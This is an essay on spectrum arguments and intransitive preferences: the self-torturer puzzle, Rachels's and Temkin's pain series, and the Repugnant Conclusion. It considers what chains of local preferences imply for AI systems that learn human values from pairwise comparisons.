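# Spectrum arguments and iterated local preferences as evidence about what people value

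## The question and the terms it needs

A person can prefer every option in a long row to the one before it and still prefer the first option to the last. For example, suppose someone with a 40-hour week can add up to 40 more hours at $50 each. The first extra hour seems worth taking, because $50 is useful and an hour of one evening is no great loss. Each later hour seems worth taking for the same reason. But when they compare an 80-hour week directly with their original 40-hour week, they prefer the 40 hours, even though choosing them means giving up the extra $2,000.

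Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied such rows as puzzles about rational choice and value. The rows also raise a practical question for value learning, the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want from their choices and judgements. Should such a system conclude that this person wants an 80-hour week?

The forty-one possible working weeks form a chain, a finite sequence of options, each slightly different from the one before. A local preference is a preference between neighbours, such as 57 hours over 56. Joining up the local preferences gives the stepwise conclusion, which ranks 80 hours above 40. The direct judgement is the person's answer when they compare 40 and 80 hours directly.

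In what follows, x₀ is the 40-hour week, x₁ is the 41-hour week, and so on up to x₄₀, and A ≻ B means "the person prefers A to B". The local preferences are x₁ ≻ x₀, x₂ ≻ x₁, and so on to x₄₀ ≻ x₃₉. Transitivity is the principle that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. By transitivity, the first two local preferences imply x₂ ≻ x₀. Adding x₃ ≻ x₂ gives x₃ ≻ x₀, and after thirty-nine such inferences the result is x₄₀ ≻ x₀. But the direct judgement is x₀ ≻ x₄₀. Nobody can prefer each of two things to the other, so the local preferences, transitivity and the direct judgement cannot all hold.

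Spectrum arguments follow a general recipe, which Voorhoeve and Binmore describe in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* as a repeatable action that brings a significant benefit with a negligible drawback, in a situation where the drawbacks of many repetitions outweigh the benefits. They defend transitivity, and accept that this means a person with intransitive preferences has made a mistake and must revise at least one pairwise preference. They add that a good defence should also locate the mistake, either in how the person pictures the situation or in how they weigh it up.

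### Preference, transitivity and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea above coffee from their own point of view. They need not think that tea is good, or that it is better for anyone else. Someone who ranks neither drink above the other is indifferent.

If this tea drinker also prefers coffee to water, transitivity requires them to prefer tea to water. We can also require indifference to be transitive, but a simple case seems to violate this. Imagine a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. No drinker can taste a single grain, so someone who likes coffee unsweetened is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. A defender of transitivity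 can attribute the drinker's indifference to a dull palate, but the extra hours are harder to explain because the worker positively wants each one.

A cycle is a series of preferences that leads back to its starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives the example of Jay, who can take one of three jobs. One is very stimulating but badly paid, one is fairly stimulating and decently paid, and one is dull but very well paid. Jay prefers the very stimulating job to the fairly stimulating one, and the fairly stimulating one to the dull one, because in each case the difference in pay seems too small to justify the loss of stimulation. But Jay prefers the dull job to the very stimulating one because the difference in pay is large. Researchers disagree about how often real people have such preferences. *Dynamic Choice* cites experiments that suggest they are common,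 while *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), which reconsiders data from more than twenty studies, finds no unambiguous evidence of them.

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A and pays a dealer ten cents to swap it for C, another ten to swap C for B, and another ten to swap B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer could repeat the trades. The argument assumes that she would pay something for every preferred exchange, whatever trades she has already made, and a critic can deny that.

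Logicians have weaker substitutes for transitivity, such as acyclicity, which only forbids cycles. But the worker's forty-one judgements form a cycle, x₄₀ ≻ x₃₉ ≻ … ≻ x₁ ≻ x₀ ≻ x₄₀, so anyone who wants to keep all of them must give up acyclicity too.

A utility function assigns one number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. For the tea drinker, we could assign 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water, or 300, 20 and 1, since only the order matters. No such function exists for a cycle, because Jay's first job would need a higher number than the second, the second a higher number than the third, and the third a higher number than the first.

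### Three kinds of chain

The forty-one working weeks can pose three quite different problems, depending on what happens to the person on the way.

In the simplest version, the worker only compares the forty-one weeks on a list, taking as long as they like and revising earlier answers if they want to. Neither the options nor the worker changes during the process, and the only problem is that the answers are inconsistent with one another.

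In another version, the worker makes a series of irreversible choices, such as signing a new contract each month with no right to reduce the hours later. The worker's local preferences then determine the hours they end up with. *Dynamic Choice* is about series of choices that serve a person badly although each choice seems to serve them well. The philosopher Warren Quinn found this in ordinary eating, where very many bites make a person look fatter although no single bite does. His most famous example is the self-torturer, who accepts money for a thousand tiny increases in an electric current.

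A cycle is neither necessary nor sufficient for a bad end of this sort. The stamp collector loses nothing until a dealer turns up, and someone without a cycle can still reach a poor outcome through their own choices. In a case from the philosopher John Broome, Abraham must decide whether to obey God and sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that neither obeying nor refusing is better and that they are not equally good. Then Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain and just as reasonably turn back at its foot. But turning back is plainly worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. Impatience can do similar harm, as when a person plans to save for retirement but their preference changes to spending each time the moment to save arrives. A bad end alone therefore does not show that a person's preferences are cyclic.

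In the remaining version, the steps change the person who judges. Suppose that as the hours grow, the worker loses touch with friends and work becomes the worker's main interest, so that at 80 hours the worker would not go back. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on preferences lists habit formation, imitation of other people and the wish to reduce inner conflict among social scientists' explanations for such changes. The worker prefers 40 hours to 80 when working 40, and the reverse when working 80. These preferences don't contradict each other, because transitivity constrains the preferences that one person holds at one time. But someone has to decide which of the two direct judgements counts, the earlier or the later.

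### What "what the person values" can mean

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things a designer might try to align an AI system with. Three of them are readings of "what the person values" that matter for chains: what the person chooses, what they would endorse on reflection, and what is good for them. These can differ for the same worker, who might accept an 80-hour week, settle on 50 hours after a weekend of calm thought, and be healthiest at 40.

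People's choices are observable, but they are a doubtful guide to what people value. Gabriel points out that people choose things that harm them, for example out of ignorance or addiction, and that people with few opportunities may come to want less than they otherwise would. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal in their choices are not enough for alignment, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more broadly to basing alignment on preferences.

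*Overearning*, by Hsee and collaborators, reports an experiment that comes close to the worker's case. Participants could listen to music or earn chocolates by listening to noise. After earning twelve chocolates, some received a message that they had reached their limit, while others could keep earning. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, those with the limit worked less and rated themselves happier. Hsee and collaborators conclude that people tend to work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough. The experiment is good evidence that what people choose can differ from what makes them happiest. It is weaker evidence that local preferences conflict with a direct judgement, because people who accumulate mindlessly may never have compared one more chocolate with one fewer.

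Reflection may correct such errors. On a standard account, a person's ideally considered preferences are those they would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which takes this account from the philosopher Richard Arneson, adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out these ideal preferences from someone's actual ones. It is even harder to pin down what is good for a person. Different theories of welfare identify it with material conditions, the satisfaction of wishes, or states of mind such as happiness.

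A chain means something different on each reading. If values are choices, forty-one conflicting choices are just a fact about behaviour, though one that makes it hard for a system to act on them. If values are what a person would endorse on reflection, the conflict is a reason to reflect further, and Voorhoeve and Binmore expect a rational person who sees it to revise their preferences. If the question is what is good for the worker, each local preference is only evidence, and the worker may be wrong about any step or about the endpoints.

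All three readings concern one person, but much of the philosophical literature concerns betterness, a relation that might hold between two states of the world whatever anyone prefers. Rachels (1998), for example, argues that "all things considered better" is not transitive. The evidence in such arguments still comes partly from preferences. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* describes Rachels and the philosopher Larry Temkin as relying on sequences of cases over which our actual preferences appear not to be transitive.

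An argument about betterness does not by itself settle a question about preference, or vice versa. Andreou (2019), in *Better than*, argues for keeping the presumption that "better than" has no cycles even if rational preference can have them. If that is right, the worker's cycle does not show that an 80-hour week is both better and worse than a 40-hour one. Equally, a proof that betterness is transitive would not show which week the worker prefers. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, discusses Quinn's and Temkin's arguments side by side, and they have much in common. But Quinn's target is orthodox decision theory, a theory of how to choose, and Temkin's is the relation "better than", so a good reply to one may not answer the other.

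### Why a system that learns values meets the problem

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people find it easier to compare two things than to give each a calibrated score. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, accordingly describes pairwise comparisons as a primary way AI systems learn human preferences. But even a modest number of options produces many pairs. Forty-one working weeks make 820 pairs, of which only forty are neighbours. *RightDiff* (2026) draws on a pool of about 109,000 comparisons to train a reward model, a program that learns from such comparisons to evaluate an AI's outputs. That many comparisons would cover every pair among about 467 options, and a language model can give far more answers than that to a single question.

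So the learner has to extend a few judgements to options that nobody has judged. Gabriel notes that this is hard for systems that learn from behaviour, because many different utility functions fit the same behaviour, and behaviour gives little evidence about situations that people rarely meet. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a system which optimises a learned score tends to move towards options where the comparisons barely constrain that score. Current reward models are far from reliable at extending judgements in this way. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 of them could pick the response that suited a particular user's preference, and the best succeeded 49.27% of the time.

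Pukdee and colleagues show that it also matters how well the comparisons connect the options. A chain connects them minimally, with a single path between any two options, so a learner with only the local preferences can relate 40 hours to 80 only through every workweek in between. Any utility function that fits those forty preferences must give the 80-hour week the highest number. A system that maximised such a function would steer the worker towards 80 hours, though the worker had never compared 80 hours with 40. That ranking would come from the decision to use a utility function, which requires transitivity.

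Asking for the direct judgement reveals the conflict but doesn't resolve it, since no utility function fits all forty-one judgements. The forty local preferences don't prevail just by outnumbering the direct judgement, because their number depends on how finely the chain happens to be cut. If the employer had offered the same extra work in half-hours, there would have been eighty local preferences for the longer week, but the worker would have had no more reason to want it.

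## The self-torturer: a thousand choices that each look right

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a portable medical device that runs an electric current through the person wearing it. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one setting to the next that the wearer cannot feel the difference. At the start of each week he may try out any settings he likes. The dial then returns to where it was, and he can either leave it there or move it up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000 and cannot be undone.

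He can feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and at 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would give back all $10 million to return to 0. Reaching 1,000 would take a thousand weeks, a little over nineteen years. White (2015) notes in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that the pain need not be especially intense at any moment to be that bad, because it would last for the rest of the man's life.

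The self-torturer's preferences therefore form the same kind of cycle as those of the worker with the growing week. He prefers each setting to the one below it, since each move brings money and no pain he can feel, yet he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Unlike the worker, who lost a little leisure with each extra hour, he seems to lose nothing with each move of the dial.

Quinn holds that these preferences are reasonable although they are cyclic. He also holds that the man should decide in advance on a sensible place to stop, and then stop there, even though he will prefer one more step when the time comes. In Quinn's view, a reasonable strategy still binds the person who adopted it as long as it correctly anticipated the later facts, including that person's preferences. Philosophers call it "resolute choice" when someone carries out an earlier plan against a present preference.

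Orthodox theorists reject the first conclusion. Quinn believed that, under the standard theory of rational choice, the man should turn up the dial step by step. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that a theorist would tell him to revise his preferences, as they would anyone with cyclic preferences. But Quinn was asking what the man should do given the preferences he has. Portmore adds, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, that the man may be unable to change them.

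### Stopping where he planned to stop

The self-torturer cannot plan to stop at his favourite setting because he doesn't have one. He prefers each setting to the one below it, but he prefers 0 to 1,000, the highest. Quinn's solution is to compare only settings that are far apart. White gives an example, using a rule from the philosopher Erik Carlson. The man considers 0, 50, 100 and so on, and finds that he prefers 300 to every lower setting on this shorter list, but that 350 is definitely worse than some earlier one. If no finer spacing gives him as clear a reversal, he should plan to stop at 300.

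Suppose he reaches 300. He has learnt nothing new, but he still prefers 301 and could stop there. The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that the man can foresee regretting the move, because abandoning the plan is likely to start him on the slide towards unbearable pain. This is a sensible warning for someone who cannot trust himself, but it has less force for a man who really would stop at 301. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine someone who plans to stop at 25 but changes her mind when she gets there and stops at 26. She prefers 26 to 25, and it is hard to say what she did wrong.

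Portmore shows that a problem arises if the man always does what he ought to do and knows this about himself. If he ought to take every step that leads to a setting he prefers, he will take all thousand, so taking the first step means ending up at setting 1,000. He prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so he ought not to take the first step. But he also prefers setting 1 to setting 0 and could stop at 1, so he ought to take it. The contradiction comes from judging the first step in two ways, by where the man could stop afterwards and by where he would in fact stop.

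Portmore rejects both ways, and argues that a step can be the best one available by the man's own preferences and still not be what he ought to do. In his example, a man called Quintin has resolved to stop at 50, expecting 51 to tempt him. Quintin could reach 51 by knocking the dial accidentally, but he can't choose to do that. To turn it deliberately, he would have to reconsider his resolution because of the temptation he made it to resist. Portmore thinks this would be an inappropriate response to Quintin's reasons, and that nobody ought to do what they can do only by responding inappropriately to their reasons. Quintin may still change his mind if something relevant has changed, such as how he ranks his ends.

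This view has a strange consequence, which Portmore accepts. Quintin ought not to turn the dial to 51, but if he had a pill that would cause him to move there, he should take it, because he would be better off at 51. Portmore's main reason for the ban on reconsidering is that it is intuitive, but a reader who sees nothing wrong with stopping at 26 instead of 25 may not share the intuition.

White has a more general objection to relying on plans. A man who never makes one might assume he will stop before the pain gets too bad, take the money every week and end up at 1,000. He has clearly gone wrong, though he has abandoned no plan. Failing to plan does not seem to be his serious error, because a second man could also fail to plan but avoid that error by happening to stop in good time. Portmore replies that a person must make a resolution once it becomes risky to go on without one, so the first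 man went wrong each time he advanced after that point.

White's own solution doesn't require the man to have actually made a plan. He may move up only if the move could have been a step in a plan he could reasonably have adopted at the start. If 300 was the highest reasonable target, he may not go on to 301, whatever he planned, if anything. White argues that a man who knew from the start what lay ahead must answer for going from 0 to 400, not merely from 399 to 400.

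The rule gives weight to options that the man can no longer choose, which looks like the sunk cost fallacy. White defends the rule with the example of someone who promised to bring home milk. If the shop on the way home closes early, they don't have to make a long detour to another. But if they missed the shop because they stopped for a beer, they should make the detour, even though it is just as long. What people have already done can therefore affect what they should do next.

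If 300 is a reasonable target, White's rule lets Quintin go on to 51, while Portmore's principle forbids it. White's verdict seems better here, because nothing bad happens to Quintin if he stops at 51. But Portmore fairly asks why a man who cares only about money and pain should care whether a step fits a plan he never made. White's answer appeals to responsibility, which goes beyond the only standard Quinn allowed, the satisfaction of the man's preferences.

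All this advice assumes that the man can identify a good stopping point at the start. Budolfson (2024) doubts this in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. By trying out the dial, the man can learn how a setting feels, but not what it is like to live with both that pain and millions of dollars. He would learn that gradually, and might not recognise the good settings until he had passed most of them. If so, real people will rarely meet Quinn's condition that the strategy was based on correct expectations about the later facts.

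### Why some neighbouring settings must feel different

Quinn's case for the self-torturer's preferences rests on the claim that no single step changes how the man feels. In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that this cannot be true of every step. They add a trial period in which the self-torturer tries the settings in different orders and describes each as "not painful", "slightly painful" and so on. He then receives a report of how often he used each description at each setting.

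Voorhoeve and Binmore use the same idea in a short proof about a self-torturer called Alice. A setting may feel different to Alice on different occasions, so they give each setting n a distribution, Dₙ, of how often she reports each level of discomfort there. They define two settings as feeling the same when their distributions are identical. If every pair of neighbouring settings felt the same, then D₀ = D₁, D₁ = D₂, and so on to D₉₉₉ = D₁₀₀₀, so D₀ would equal D₁₀₀₀. But Alice feels no discomfort at 0 and excruciating pain at 1,000, so at least one pair of neighbours must have different distributions.

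The proof works for any number of steps, so making them smaller does not avoid its conclusion. It also does not require Alice to have unusually sharp senses. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts is crude, but if the voltage rises in tiny steps, one step must still change the display from 0 to 1.

Voorhoeve and Binmore give hypothetical figures for settings 10 and 11:

| | Setting 10 | Setting 11 |
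|---|---|---|
| Money | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Chance of no discomfort | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Chance of slight discomfort | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Each chance is the probability of feeling a given level of discomfort at any one time. Moving from 10 to 11 earns Alice $10,000 but puts her in slight discomfort for an extra one per cent of her time, or about 146 days over forty years. She may well think that worth it. But she is now weighing discomfort against money, and she might decide differently higher up the dial, where she would spend the extra time in great pain.

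Neighbouring settings seem to feel alike partly because two settings can be indistinguishable when Alice compares them only with each other. Voorhoeve and Binmore suppose that her experience depends partly on the setting she has just left. In their example, when she goes straight from 0 to 750, she reports great pain 51% of the time and very great pain 49% of the time. When she goes straight from 0 to 751, the percentages are reversed. But when she switches between 750 and 751, she gives each report half the time at both settings. However long she switched between them, she would not discover the difference that appears when she starts from 0. Her memory could also hide a difference, if her recollection of the first shock always shifted to match the second.

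The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in a blog post, *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), that two pains can differ even if the person cannot tell them apart. Suppose the self-torturer finds setting 3 more painful than setting 1 but cannot tell 3 from 2. This is indirect evidence that 2 is more painful than 1, even if they feel alike when he compares them directly. A reader objects in the comments that Quinn's self-torturer cannot tell neighbouring settings apart even by such indirect comparisons.

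That cannot be true of every pair. The man can tell 0 from 1,000. If 1 compares with every other setting just as 0 does, he can also tell 1 from 1,000. Repeating the argument for 2, 3 and so on implies that he can tell 999 from 1,000, but those are neighbours, which he cannot tell apart. So an indirect comparison must distinguish at least one pair of neighbours, at least if there is always a definite answer to whether he can tell two settings apart.

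Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that such evidence matters to the self-torturer, who may care only about how he feels now and not about what he would say on other occasions. In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) reaches a similar result without using reports of experience. Elga imagines a machine that inflicts discomfort on a victim at levels from 0 to 1,000. We must give the victim one of two lottery tickets, and the lottery then draws a number k from 1 to 1,000. The first ticket sets the machine to level k, and the second to level k − 1.

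If no level is worse than the one below it, the first ticket leaves the victim no worse off whichever number comes up. It would then be permissible to give the victim the first ticket, and so, Elga argues, the first ticket is not worse. But the first ticket is clearly worse, because both tickets offer the same chances of levels 1 to 999, and the first adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of level 1,000 where the second adds the same chance of level 0. So anyone who says every step is harmless must deny something that looks obvious, such as that an act is permissible if it is certain not to make the only person it affects worse off.

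These arguments show that some step makes the pain worse, but not that any step is a bad trade. A small increase in pain may still be worth $10,000, so the puzzle remains. To find a stopping point, an orthodox theorist must also assume, as Budolfson spells out, that the man has a single value function covering both money and pain.

For example, let the value of setting n be v(n) = 20√n − n. The first term is the value of the money, which rises more slowly as he gets richer, and the second is the badness of the pain. Then v(0) = 0, v(100) = 100 and v(1,000) is about −368. The best setting is 100. The step from 99 to 100 gains about 0.0025, and the step from 100 to 101 loses about the same amount. More generally, if v(1,000) is lower than v(0), the thousand changes in value add up to a negative number, so at least one of them must be negative. On this view the man is wrong to prefer every step.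 Budolfson compares this to how economists work out the best level of pollution, where beyond some point the benefit of a little more pollution is smaller than the harm.

The conclusion holds only for someone whose values fit such a function, and the self-torturer's values in Quinn's case do not. Tenenbaum and Raffman add a case in which the steps do not get worse. Suppose each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Every choice about the next cigarette is identical, so it seems that an orthodox theorist must tell a smoker with stable preferences to smoke either every time or never. Yet it seems perfectly reasonable to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit.

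### Keeping the preferences and explaining the mistake

Even if there is a best setting, going one step past it may seem harmless. Budolfson imagines a man at his best setting who gets a one-time offer of $10,000 to move up by one. In the numerical example, he would lose 0.0025 units of value by accepting, and it seems harsh to call him irrational for taking the money.

Tenenbaum and Raffman turn this thought into a condition on any good solution, which they call Non-Segmentation. The solution must require the self-torturer to stop before the end of the full series, but allow him to take the higher of two neighbouring settings whenever he faces that choice in isolation. White's rule satisfies the condition because it lets him choose 800 if his only options are 799 and 800, but not if he could have stopped at 300.

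Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac who receives the same offers as the self-torturer but forgets each one, blames the pain on an accidental injury and expects no more offers. He too ends up in agony, yet he does not seem irrational. So the ordinary self-torturer's mistake must have something to do with knowing about the series of offers.

In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, Andreou (2015) argues that philosophers have described the puzzle misleadingly. They usually ask how a series of rational choices can foreseeably lead the man to an option that serves his preferences worse than the one he started with. But his preferences form a cycle, so whichever setting he ends up with, he likes another one more. According to Budolfson, Andreou's book *Choosing Well* (2023) explains the man's mistake by adding a ranking of categories, such as great and terrible, to his preferences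 between single settings. On this account, a rational self-torturer stops somewhere in the best category available, even though he would prefer the next setting up.

Appealing to categories explains what is wrong with setting 1,000 without faulting any of the local preferences. But an orthodox theorist can explain the categories too. Budolfson points out that the great settings may simply be those near the peak of the value function. The categories therefore do not show that the cyclic preferences are rational.

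Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the self-torturer's mistake lies in the pattern of choices as a whole. They compare the self-torturer to someone writing a book. The writer could skip any one moment of work and still finish, and would often rather do something else, but would never finish by always doing so. To be rational, the writer must therefore do enough work over the whole period, and may work at a given moment even when reading another newspaper article looks better. A book differs from an errand in that there is no last moment at which the author must write. Someone who could run the errand at any of seven shops on the way home must stop at the seventh if they have passed the other six.

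Tenenbaum and Raffman call such undertakings vague projects, and living a life relatively free of pain is one of them. No single step is irrational, because there is no setting at which the self-torturer must stop, but it is still irrational never to stop. The two philosophers call this top-down irrationality.

White objects that the vague-project account leaves unclear when such a project permits someone to turn down a better option. Suppose a nuclear plant near your office leaks radiation, and staying to work on an article would probably shorten your life considerably. Staying would be absurd, even though writing is part of a vague project, because you could easily finish the article elsewhere. A natural explanation is that one should take an option that greatly helps one project if the alternative makes no noticeable difference to any. But that principle also seems to require the self-torturer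 to take the $10,000 every time.

Elson raises a different worry in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. The argument fails if vague projects merely reproduce the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Elson argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman do not rule this out, even for the self-torturer.

### What his choices are evidence of

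If the dial stops at 300, an observer who sees only its weekly positions cannot tell why. The man may have decided that 301 was not worth the extra pain, as orthodox theorists would expect. Or he may prefer 301 but be carrying out a plan to stop at 300, as Quinn recommends. So even a refusal to turn the dial further is doubtful evidence of a local preference.

Suppose the dial reaches 1,000. The man may be Quinn's self-torturer, who would give back $10 million to be at 0, or the amnesiac, who never knew that he was in a series. He may also be someone who minds pain very little and wanted the money all along. All three would leave the same record of a thousand willing steps. None of those steps was a choice between 0 and 1,000, and his never going back doesn't show that he preferred 1,000, because the device did not allow him to go back. To find out whether he wanted setting 1,000, the observer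 would have to let him return to 0 by giving back all the money, an exchange that Quinn ruled out.

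## Spectrum arguments in ethics and the cost of each way out

The steps in the self-torturer's puzzle are too small for him to feel. The philosopher Stuart Rachels devised a similar puzzle in which people can feel every step and only have to judge which of two pains is worse, not choose where to stop.

Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, sets out the puzzle with twenty-six possible lives, labelled A to Z. Life A contains one year of excruciating agony. Life B contains two years of slightly less intense pain, and with each later life the duration doubles again and the pain becomes slightly milder. Life Z contains 2²⁵ years, or about 33.6 million, of pain no worse than a hangnail. All the lives are equally long, and we can imagine the person being unconscious for the rest of each one.

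B seems worse than A to many people, because its pain lasts twice as long and is hardly any milder. C seems worse than B for the same reason, and so on down to Z. By transitivity, Z is worse than A. But when people compare A and Z directly, many judge A worse, because no amount of mild discomfort seems as bad as a year of agony.

Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, states the premises of such an argument separately:

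- Finite Spectrum: a finite list of pain intensities runs from torture down to a hangnail, with only a slight difference between neighbours.
- Tradeoffs: for any length of pain at one intensity, some much longer pain at a slightly lower intensity is worse.
- Transitivity: the relation "worse than" is transitive.

Together they imply that some number of years of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture. Tradeoffs does not specify how much longer the milder pain must last, so it doesn't matter if someone thinks doubling is too little. Rachels's original series multiplied the duration by a hundred each time and ended with 10⁵⁰ years.

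In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) describes testing the two conflicting judgements on thousands of people at his lectures. He first asks whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. He then asks people to choose between two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture that the victim later forgets, and the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. He estimates that over 95% choose the shorter, slightly worse pain in the first case and the extra bite in the second, however long the lives last.

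These informal polls suggest that both judgements are common. But Temkin's audiences accepted a general rule about pains of unspecified intensity and didn't judge every pair of neighbours in a chain. Someone could accept the rule but reject one of its applications.

### Whether the pains ever become mild

Voorhoeve and Binmore argue in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox* that people can accept Rachels and Temkin's assumptions about pain without having intransitive preferences. They compare the spectrum argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles seems unable to catch a tortoise because he must first reach each place it has just left. Zeno's mistake was to assume that infinitely many stages must take forever. Similarly, a series of pains could become milder at every step without ever becoming mild, if the drops in intensity kept shrinking.

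For example, suppose the badness of a pain with intensity i that lasts t years is i × t/(1 + t). The fraction t/(1 + t) is a half after one year and 0.9 after nine years, and it approaches 1 without ever reaching it. A longer pain is therefore always worse than a shorter one of the same intensity, but its badness never reaches i. A series could begin like this:

| Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|
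| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 80 | 2 | 53.3 |
| 70 | 4 | 56 |
| 65 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 62 | 30 | 60 |

Each pain is milder, longer and worse than the one before it, and the series can go on forever. A pain's badness is always lower than its intensity, so we can choose a new intensity between the two and make the new pain last long enough to be worse. For example, after the last row we could add 99 years at intensity 61, which has a badness of about 60.4.

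But no pain in the series can have an intensity of 50 or less, because its badness would be below 50, and the first pain had a badness of 50. If a hangnail has an intensity of 1, the series never reaches it, and its badness stays below 1 however long it lasts. Someone who ranks pains by this formula can therefore say both that every pain has a milder but worse successor and that no amount of hangnail pain is as bad as a year of agony. Their ranking is transitive because it follows the order of the numbers.

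Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, replies that this objection depends on how one reads the claim about trade-offs. On the weaker reading, the "slight" difference can vary from pain to pain, as in the table, where the drops shrink from 20 to 3. On the stronger reading, one fixed difference works for every pain. If that difference is 1, ninety-nine steps lead from 100 to 1. Carlson finds the stronger reading just as plausible, and adds that people probably cannot distinguish infinitely many intensities.

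If the only intensities are the whole numbers from 100 down to 1, the formula violates the Tradeoffs premise. Fifty-one years at intensity 51 have a badness of about 50.02, and no length of time at intensity 50 can be that bad. Anyone who accepts Tradeoffs for every step on the list must therefore reject the formula. If they also accept transitivity, they must conclude that enough hangnail pain is worse than a year of agony. Pummer's argument already includes this repair, because his Finite Spectrum premise uses a fixed standard for a slight difference.

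Pummer also shows how to make each step easier to accept by dividing it into smaller ones. The first replaces only 1% of the years of pain at one intensity with a much longer time at the next intensity down. The second replaces another 1% in the same way, and so on until none of the more intense pain remains. Each replacement seems to make things worse, and together they lead from one intensity to the next one down.

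### Adding happy people

A person who lives for more than 33 million years is hard to imagine, but similar arguments work with ordinary lives. In a review of Temkin's 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*, Kraut describes one about depression. It begins with ten people who are severely depressed six days a week. The next group is fifty people who are slightly less depressed, five days a week. The last is an enormous population whose members feel rather low once a month.

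The most famous case about populations is the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that however good the lives of ten billion people are, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Few people find this acceptable, but a short argument leads to it.

Population A consists of ten billion people at welfare level 100, on a scale where a life at 0 is only just not worth living. Adding ten billion more people at level 50 produces population A+, which seems no worse than A, since the original people lose nothing and the newcomers have lives worth living. Philosophers call this change "mere addition". In population B, the same twenty billion people are all at level 80. The average in A+ was 75, so B has both more welfare and more equality, and it seems better than A+. It seems to follow that B is better than A.

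We can repeat both changes. Each round doubles the population by adding people at half the existing level of welfare, then brings everyone to 80% of the level at which the round began. After twenty rounds there are about ten quadrillion people, each at a level just above 1. If every round is an improvement, this last population is better than the first.

In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield reports that Temkin makes three judgements about the first round. A is better than B when they are the only two options, B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A. These judgements violate transitivity, but they form a strict cycle only if A+ is better than A. Temkin suggests that this holds in some variations of the case. Someone who denies that A+ is better can say instead that A and A+ are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are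 not equally good.

### Different standards for different comparisons

Rachels rejects transitivity because he thinks pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind. Neighbouring pains in his series are of the same kind, so a large difference in duration can decide which is worse, but it cannot decide whether agony is worse than a hangnail.

Temkin used to reject transitivity too. He now claims only that transitivity and the two judgements about pain cannot all be true. He compares himself to a juggler with too many precious balls, who catches each falling ball by letting go of another. But he still thinks transitivity could fail, and he explains how.

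On what Temkin calls the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features. We could then in principle give each outcome a number for its goodness, and "better than" would be transitive because "greater than" is. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter can depend on which outcomes we are comparing. In the pain series, people roughly multiply intensity by duration when they compare A with B, but when they compare A with Z they ask how badly each pain affects a life, and the extra years of mild pain hardly count.

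Kraut gives a less exotic example, a league with three baseball teams. The first always beats the second through better pitching, the second always beats the third through better batting, and the third always beats the first through better strategy. Kraut suggests that each team may really be better than the one it beats, since a different skill matters in each match. But each team wins half its games, so one could just as well call them equally good.

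Handfield invents a relation that shows more clearly how changing standards can produce a cycle. One person is "more ertnog" than another if they are at least two inches taller or, when their heights are closer than that, if they are heavier. Take three people with these measurements:

| | Height (inches) | Weight (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70 | 180 |
| Ben | 71 | 170 |
| Cal | 72 | 160 |

"Ertnog" is an invented word. Ann is more ertnog than Ben, and Ben is more ertnog than Cal, because the first of each pair is heavier. But Cal is more ertnog than Ann, although she is heavier, because he is two inches taller. The rule is clear, and each verdict depends only on the two people compared. So a relation can have cycles without being incoherent, though this does not show that "better than" is such a relation.

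Handfield also argues that Temkin's judgements about populations may not conflict. If value depends on which options are available, the fact that A is better than B when they are the only options does not settle how they compare when A+ is also available. The ranking could still be transitive for every fixed set of options. The drawback is that adding an option may reverse some rankings. If A is the best of the three populations when all are available, it is better than A+ in that setting, even if A+ is better than A when there is no third option.

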